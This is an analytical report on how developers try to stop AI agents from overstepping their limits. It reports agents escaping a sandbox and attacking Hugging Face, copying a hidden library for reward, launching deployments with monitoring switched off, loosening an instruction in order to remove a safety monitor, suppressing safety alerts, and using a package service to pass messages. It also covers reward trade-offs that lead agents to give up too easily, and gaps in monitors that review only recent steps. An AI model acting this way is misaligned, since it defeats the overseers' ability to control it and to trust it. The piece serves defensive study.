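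Much of an agent's usefulness comes from trying another way when it meets an obstacle. If an agent oversteps at 1% of obstacles and tries another permitted route at half of the rest, about 49 out of 50 warnings triggered by trying another way will be false.

### Changing what training rewards

Developers can repair faulty training tasks before the habits form. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines from September 2026 that call for AI agents and people to check the tasks. The checks take staff time and computing power, and they may remove hard tasks that a model could have learned from.

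Deleting every task that no model has solved would miss the harmful ones, where an attempt succeeded by overstepping and so made the task look solvable. ExploitGym's creators think at least 30% of its tasks (about 270) are impossible in the intended way, but OpenAI counts only 198 that no model has solved. If both numbers are right, deleting those 198 would leave about 70 impossible tasks.

Agents can also take shortcuts on solvable tasks. In one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing how a hidden copy behaved. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward.

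New restrictions can also create obstacles. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's most capable models should now be trained without live internet access. Because OpenAI's agents probed their environment more when they expected internet access and didn't have it, the company will have to adapt any tasks that need the internet.

Developers can also reward an agent for stopping. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is increasingly using graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The advantage formula shows what such a grader has to do. Suppose an agent attempts an impossible task eight times. In one attempt it oversteps and gets the result, in three it correctly reports the block, and in four it simply fails.

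| What earns a reward of 1 | Advantage of the overstep | Advantage of each report |
|---|---|---|
| Only the result | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| The result or a correct report | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| A correct report, or a result without an overstep | −0.77 | +1.29 |

If the grader rewards reports but doesn't detect oversteps, training strengthens both equally. Rewarding the agent for stopping therefore works best when the grader also checks how the agent got its result.

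The cost is that the agent may give up too easily. If any report earns 0.3, the agent does better by stopping whenever its chance of success is below 30%. The developer can instead reward reports only on tasks it knows to be impossible, for example because it removed a necessary permission. Let b be the probability that a task is impossible, and q the chance of success if it isn't. With a reward of 1 for a correct report, reporting earns b on average and trying earns (1 − b)q, so reporting pays better if

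b > q / (1 + q).

When q is 50%, the threshold is one-third. An agent that puts b at 40% would therefore stop, even though the task would be solvable in six cases out of ten. A smaller reward for reports would make the agent try more often, but it would also make overstepping more attractive if the grader sometimes misses it.

Users may be able to get some of the same benefit without retraining the model. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), the wording of the instructions changed how runs on impossible tasks ended. A user could, for example, tell the agent that clearly reporting that it is blocked is an acceptable result.

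### Permissions and limits during the run

If permissions expired at the end of each subtask, the agent in the online shop would lose access to the customer table before the script could contact outside servers. This would break the chain without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions.

Granting permissions separately for each subtask requires more approvals. Suppose a job has 20 subtasks that each need two permissions, and each approval takes ten minutes. The agent then waits almost seven hours, compared with 50 minutes if five lasting permissions cover the whole job. People who receive 40 requests may also read them less carefully. Automatic approval would save time on routine requests, but a program that checks requests one by one can miss the same combinations as a person.

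Whatever the agent creates has to expire as well. Otherwise, in the database example, the stored credential would outlast the role. OpenAI found a similar gap in its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), agents several times launched new deployments with monitoring switched off, so the company was still monitoring the agents but not the deployments they had launched.

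After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this and many other security changes together caused significant costs and delays. In August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for more secure environments. We can't tell how much of the delay the privilege change caused.

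Restating limits takes far fewer tokens. Repeating a 300-token list every 50 actions adds only 6,000 tokens over 1,000 actions. This can prevent an agent from breaking a rule that compaction dropped, and it complements training a model to remember instructions.

A limit on what an agent may do can change when an agent restates it. In one case that OpenAI disclosed in October, an agent told never to disable a safety monitor handed the job to another agent with a looser version of that instruction, and both then read the looser version as permission to remove the monitor. A harness that copied the original wording would have avoided that change. In another case, an agent remembered an instruction not to post messages but eventually applied it to automatic safety alerts too, and had them suppressed. Repeating that instruction could have made the problem worse, because the agent needed a clearer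 limit.

Writing clear limits takes work before the run starts. Arora thinks many organizations deploy agents without specifying what the agents may do, which leaves a monitor with only a vague standard of good behaviour to check against.

### Reviewing the whole run

OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model checks the trajectory so far, not just the latest action. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

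OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the larger system the company had by October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how the layers work. Small classifiers first check the model's activations for worrying patterns. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent can read all the available transcripts, including those from before the agent compacted its context. For internal Codex use and frontier reinforcement learning, every run goes straight to the reviewer, which checks it after each turn and at each compaction.

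This takes less computation than rereading the full history every time, but it may leave a gap, because the system examines the full history only after something in the recent part looks suspicious. In the online shop, a request to fetch exchange rates looks harmless if the permission to read customer data is no longer in the context. The reviewer would have seen both permissions, but perhaps never in the same check.

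OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers. False alarms also take up people's time. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs contain a harmful chain, and a monitor catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. People then have to sort through about 100 false alarms to find nine real cases. If every alarm pauses the run, each false alarm also stops useful work. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its July monitor cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

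Somebody also has to act on an alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. By November, OpenAI had a system that could halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, but a person or program still had to give the command.

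### Replays of known failures

When OpenAI replayed a small set of the long-running model's earlier failures, the July safeguards caught considerably more of them and missed only those the company judged minor. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or how often the monitor interrupted harmless work. It also warns that the model may not have misbehaved the same way each time, because of randomness and imperfect copies of the original environments.

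A small test can't rule out a substantial miss rate. If the set had contained 20 serious cases, a monitor that misses 14% of such cases would still have had about a 5% chance of catching them all (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the ones in the set.

In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack to its current monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But during its investigation, OpenAI had used its knowledge of the attack to make its monitors better at recognizing this type of behaviour. The replay shows that the system would probably catch the same attack again, but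 it is a poor measure of how well the system would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

A real case in September is better evidence because it was a new event, not a replay. A model in training got around its network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. However, this was a clear breach of a boundary, and a monitor would have much less to notice if an agent slowly accumulated permitted access. In the two cases from October, agents weakened safety monitoring during ordinary engineering work, and nothing stopped the runs automatically.

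OpenAI also tested Auto-Review on runs from the Hugging Face attack. In Auto-Review, another model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Checking single actions can therefore catch many dangerous ones when they look dangerous by themselves, as many did in that attack, but it would be less likely to help in the online shop.

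### How much the setting matters

After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold, about as much as in OpenAI's experiments with Codex.

If OpenAI tested the same model in both settings, the model's habits must depend heavily on context. In the rule C → A, the condition C includes the model's instructions as well as the obstacle, so after a refused connection the model may start probing under one system prompt and report to the user under another. This makes the habits easier to interrupt than fixed reflexes, but it also means a developer can't assume that a model that behaves well in a product is safe in a research environment.

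We can't tell from this result which part of the setting made the difference. Codex's system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, but a production harness may also give it different tools or make the work look less like a test. If the system prompt is responsible, replacing it may remove the protection.

OpenAI says the tendency "can" fall this much, but it gives neither the typical reduction nor the underlying rates. If the original rate was 50%, a hundredfold reduction would bring it to 0.5%. Showing this would take about 600 runs without a compromise. A hundred wouldn't be enough, because even a true rate of 3% would produce no compromises in 100 runs about 5% of the time. Even a precise result would come from a single evaluation, which OpenAI designed after it knew what had gone wrong.

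The newsletter thezvi criticizes this way of working, arguing that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's July account, which prompted the criticism, partly answers it. The company found that improving on tests derived from real incidents also led to safer behaviour in deployment. It gives no figures, but if behaviour also improved in situations unlike those incidents, patching known failures is more useful than the newsletter suggests. OpenAI warns, however, that future incidents may not resemble the Hugging Face attack.

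Independent evidence on these safeguards is scarce. METR and Redwood spent their six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved and did not test the replacements for the failed safeguards. *The Troy Moment* supports the general claim that instructions affect what agents do with impossible tasks, but it doesn't test OpenAI's production setup. According to The Decoder, METR wants future outside investigations to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes.

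An outside group could build new runs in which every step is permitted but the combined result is not, mix them with ordinary long jobs, and keep them all secret from the developer until the test. It should count both the chains the safeguards stop and the ordinary jobs they interrupt. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research on agents, recommends reporting violations per step and per run, because a system can look safe on average and still produce rare, catastrophic chains.
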